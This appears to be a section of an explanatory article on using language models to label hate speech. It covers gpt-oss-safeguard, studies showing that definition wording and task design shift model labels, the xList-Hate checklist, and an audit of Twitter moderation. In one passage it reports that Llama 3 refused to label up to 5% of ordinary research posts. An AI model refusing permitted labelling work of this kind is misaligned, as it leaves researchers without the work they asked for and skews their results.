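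In October 2025, OpenAI released two models that take a text and any written policy a developer supplies, and return a decision with their reasoning (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). In the setup that Mozilla.ai documents in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy becomes the system message, a standing instruction that comes before the text, and the model must end its answer with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". OpenAI's information page for the larger model, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, lists offline labelling among the intended uses. A developer can therefore use the same policy to moderate live comments and to label training data for another classifier.

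Human labels still matter in this approach. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind the released models, by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements about policies. How those experts understood a phrase like "derogatory stereotype" may affect how a model interprets it in somebody else's policy. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the new models. The new models are also hard to run on all of a platform's content, and OpenAI internally uses small classifiers to pick out what needs a closer look.

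### Adding one sentence to a definition

A researcher can have the same language model label the same comments with and without one extra sentence in the definition. This experiment is difficult with people because they remember what they have already labelled.

In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) broke 20 definitions into 14 elements, such as the target and the possible consequences. They then wrote standard phrases for the elements they wanted to test, so that two prompts could differ in only one element. Three fairly small models labelled 3,901 texts from each of three datasets: HateCheck, whose test sentences expose specific weaknesses in classifiers; Learning from the Worst, a collection of deliberately difficult examples; and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus.

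One of the added sentences explains that hate speech can be implicit and use irony, stereotypes or misinformation. The table shows macro-F1 scores, out of 100, without that sentence and with it.

| Model | HateCheck | Learning from the Worst | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 76.9 → 80.7 | 56.1 → 61.0 | 77.9 → 78.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.7 → 77.4 | 74.2 → 73.0 | 73.1 → 71.5 |
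| Flan-T5 XL | 75.7 → 75.7 | 63.0 → 63.3 | 75.0 → 74.9 |

The sentence helped Mistral, made Llama 3 slightly worse and did almost nothing for Flan-T5. The models' existing tendencies probably explain much of this. Mistral tended to miss hateful texts, so a broader definition helped correct that. Llama 3 already flagged too many harmless texts. On two of the three datasets, it did best with no definition at all, although on HateCheck this may be because the test sentences were in its training data.

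Melis and colleagues also tested a sentence stating that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech. When the definition included this sentence, Mistral's errors on harmless but misleading texts fell from 35% to 23%. But the model missed more of the harder hateful texts, so even a correct rule can make a model too cautious about labelling texts hateful.

### Comparing whole definitions

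*Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* presents HateDefCon, a collection of 493 definitions that includes laws, platform rules and dictionary entries. The paper tests three of the definitions as prompts on 500 posts from the social network Gab, half of them hateful. Llama 3 did best with the most detailed definition, from Macedonian Wikipedia, reaching an F1 score of 0.78 compared with about 0.7 for the other two. Mistral did worst with that definition (0.53) and best with a short one from a dictionary (0.58).

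Llama 3 improved partly because of what the definition covers. The Wikipedia text includes political views, and most of the hateful posts that Llama 3 caught only with that text contained terms like "liberals", "communists" or "illegal aliens". Fewer refusals also account for some of the improvement. Llama 3 declined to answer for 5% of posts with the dictionary definition and 1% with the Wikipedia one, and the researchers counted every refusal as "not hateful".

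In another of their tests, Llama 3 used a definition that covers race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and other characteristics, and flagged so few posts that its F1 score was 0.32. With a definition from Syrian law that covers only race, it flagged at least 190 posts and scored 0.74. A person who applied both definitions carefully would have flagged more posts under the broader one. The researchers conclude that models rely more on their existing concept of hate speech than on the definition they are given. That is only partly convincing, because changing the definition changed the answers a great deal, though not in the way its content would suggest.

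Larger and newer models may follow definitions more closely, but short definitions still leave a lot open to interpretation. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, gave four models one-sentence definitions of 13 kinds of harm, based on TikTok's rules. They compared the models' answers with labels that native speakers in France, Italy and Sweden had given to 300 videos. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the annotators on whether a video was harmful with a κ of 0.42, and its main category matched theirs only 29% of the time. The model received eight still frames and some text for each video, so missing information could also have caused some of the disagreement.

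### Keeping the definition and changing the task

In September 2026, researchers reported the reverse experiment, in which the definitions stayed the same and the task around them changed. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. These were the tweets from Kern and colleagues' earlier study of labelling screens. The researchers varied three features of the task:

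- The prompt asked about offensive language first, about hate speech first, or about each in a separate prompt.
- It contained one tweet or six.
- It asked for a confidence score or did not.

Combining these options gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 designs. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design, at a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. The table shows each model's average κ for both kinds of label together.

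| Model | Same design, repeated | Different designs | Human majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The median κ was 0.91 between repeated runs, 0.76 between different designs and 0.54 between the models and the human majority. Random variation doesn't explain the drop from 0.91 to 0.76, because Reiter and colleagues compared designs using each model's most common answer over three runs. A model's consistency across runs was a poor predictor of its agreement with people. Llama 4 was the most consistent, but four of the other six models agreed better with the human labels.

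The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design. Some of that range comes from the choice of model, since GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6% and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%. Researchers can't correct for the design with a single adjustment, because putting six tweets in a prompt raised the share for three models and lowered it for four.

With 3,000 tweets, the usual 95% margin of error for the share of hate speech is about 1.7 percentage points either way. Reiter and colleagues estimate that the margin grows to 11.4 points when it also includes random variation between runs and the choice of design, and to 17.7 points when it includes the choice of model as well. The total variance is then 110.6 times the variance from sampling alone, so the estimate is about as uncertain as one from a random sample of 27 tweets (3,000 divided by 110.6) with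 only sampling error.

Task design also affects human annotators, but apparently less than it affects models. The share of content labelled hate speech had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across the five versions given to people and 5.1 points across the six model designs that did not ask for confidence. The comparison is rough because people and models did not receive the same versions.

The definitions and their wording never changed, so the experiment measures only sensitivity to task design. Rewording a definition could move the labels further.

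Reiter and colleagues conclude that a model's stated confidence can't replace comparing designs. Asking for it changed some labels, and all seven models were less confident about the same tweets when given them in groups of six. But their figures suggest that confidence can still help find unstable labels. When a hate speech label changed between designs for one tweet but not for another, GPT-5.4 had been less confident about the first tweet in about 93% of pairs. The figure for the other models was between 68% and 87%. A researcher could use low confidence to choose which tweets a person should check.

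### Ten questions and a decision tree

Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, applied to models the idea of replacing one hard judgement with several easier ones. The model never has to decide whether a comment is hate speech. The method has four steps:

1. The model receives the comment and one question, such as whether the text uses a slur, blames a group for society's problems or encourages violence. The prompt also contains a short explanation of the question and a few examples.
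2. The model gives a brief reason and answers yes or no. If it refuses or uses the wrong format, a program checks which of the two answers the model considers more probable.
3. The model answers nine other questions in separate prompts, so that one answer can't influence the next.
4. A decision tree, a series of branching yes-or-no tests, converts the ten answers into a final label.

*xList-Hate* combines its ten answers using a decision tree trained on the human labels in a dataset, so the same answers can produce "hate" under a tree trained on one dataset and "not hate" under a tree trained on another. In the Maltese experiment, the researchers set the rule for combining answers themselves.

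For six of the eight models tested, the checklist was more accurate on all five test datasets than asking only whether a comment was hate speech. With Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, ROC AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.80 on HateXplain and from 0.82 to 0.92 on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. But the improvement may not have come from splitting up the judgement, because the checklist also had explanations, examples and a decision tree trained on human labels from other datasets, all of which the single question lacked.

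Asking a model about each category separately can make results much worse. In *A Comparison of Human and ChatGPT Classification Performance on Complex Social Media Data*, Green, Shea and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to recognise seven ways people object to online comments. For one of them, attacking the logic of a comment, its F1 score was about 0.65 when it chose from the full list and 0.01 when it answered a separate yes-or-no question. The separate questions came without example comments, which may be part of the reason.

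A fairer test is to compare the checklist with fine-tuning, in which researchers train the language model itself on the same human labels. The table gives ROC AUC for the Mistral model, first on new comments from the training dataset and then averaged over the other four datasets.

| Training dataset | Same dataset, fine-tuned | Same dataset, checklist | Other datasets, fine-tuned | Other datasets, checklist |
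|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| HateXplain | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Stormfront | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Across all eight models and three training datasets, fine-tuning did better than the checklist on unfamiliar datasets in 16 of 24 comparisons. But in one extreme case, a model fine-tuned on HateXplain did well on that dataset and badly on the others, while the checklist worked on all of them.

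Girón and colleagues emphasise relative accuracy, which is a classifier's score on a new dataset divided by its score on the training dataset. The checklist usually scores higher on this measure, but a low score on the training dataset also inflates it. DeBERTa, an older model, scored 0.15 on its training dataset, far worse than guessing, and had an average relative accuracy of 194%.

The checklist's clearest advantage is that people can see which answers led to a label. Girón and colleagues examined five comments on which the checklist and a fine-tuned model disagreed, and blamed several of the disagreements on bad human labels. They may be right, but the decision tree's probabilities in the examples were close to even, between 0.51 and 0.60.

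One question is whether the writer endorses a hateful message, as opposed to quoting it or using it in satire. This protects people who repeat a slur to condemn it, but it could cause errors with mocking support. In the sarcastic asylum comment, the writer uses sarcasm to insult asylum seekers. A model that recognises the sarcasm could answer that the writer doesn't endorse the message, which would make the comment less likely to be labelled hateful.

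### A written policy on a real platform

These test datasets contain far more hate than a platform does. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used the HateDay annotations to audit Twitter's moderation of tweets from 21 September 2022. The 540,000 tweets came from samples in eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. Three trained annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, using a prescriptive codebook based on Twitter's policy at the time.

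Agreement between annotators (Fleiss's κ) was 0.50 overall and ranged by language from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. It was 0.42 for the English sample, but 0.63 for the sample from India and 0.64 for the one from the United States, which used the same codebook. A shared definition therefore doesn't guarantee similar agreement when the annotators and tweets differ. On average, only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, so these scores must mostly reflect how consistently people separated offensive tweets from neutral ones. One researcher also reviewed every tweet that any annotator had called hateful, which probably made the final labels more consistent but also made them depend on one person's interpretation.

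Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The rest include tweets that users deleted themselves. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers found that hateful tweets were barely more likely than neutral ones to disappear, whereas scams were 29 percentage points more likely.

Tonneau and colleagues found no sign that the tweets annotators most confidently called hateful disappeared more often than disputed ones, as they should have if the policy's vagueness were the main obstacle to removal. Calls for violence were also no more likely to disappear than other hate. The sample had too few hateful tweets to rule out a modest difference, but unclear definitions seem unlikely to explain most of what stayed online.

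The models could not easily be used to enforce the policy automatically. GPT-5.1, given no examples, found most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging many that weren't hateful. This is hard to avoid because hateful tweets are rare. If 290 of 100,000 tweets are hateful, a model that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 2% of the others will make 261 correct flags and 1,994 wrong ones, so almost nine in ten flags will be mistakes.

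Trained classifiers were more useful for ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so Tonneau and colleagues recommend that people review those first. They estimate that this could prevent 80% of engagement with hateful English tweets for about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. Their simulation has three moderators review each tweet to limit mistakes. But three trained annotators with a detailed codebook reached a κ of only 0.42 on English tweets, so moderators would probably disagree about many tweets.

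### Whether a consistent model settles the matter

A platform could avoid these disagreements by using one model, one policy and one fixed prompt. Identical comments would then nearly always receive the same label, which is much of what a company enforcing a prescriptive standard needs.

A consistent mistake is also easier to correct than a scattered one. If a model keeps flagging quoted slurs, the company can notice the pattern, add a rule and run the new policy on old comments to see what changes. Kern and colleagues found similarly low agreement on hate speech between the majority labels from different versions of the human task, so a κ of 0.54 between a model and the human majority doesn't prove that models are worse than people.

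But repeating a prompt is more like asking one person three times than asking three people. The median κ of 0.91 shows that the models' answers were stable, not that different people could apply the definition in the same way. If a model takes the asylum comment literally, it may do so on every run. The labels also depend on which model and design a company chooses, even if its written policy doesn't mention that choice. With identical definitions, one combination found almost four times as much hate speech as another.

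If subjectivity means that reasonable people understand a comment differently, a model that gives repeatable labels doesn't remove it, because those labels reflect only one reading. Learning about the others requires asking people. A platform may be satisfied with one reading, since it has to make a decision anyway, but it needs to find out which one the model applies. Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs on the same material. For mocking support, the platform should also ask people who did not write the policy to label a sample of sarcastic comments, and score the model on those separately.
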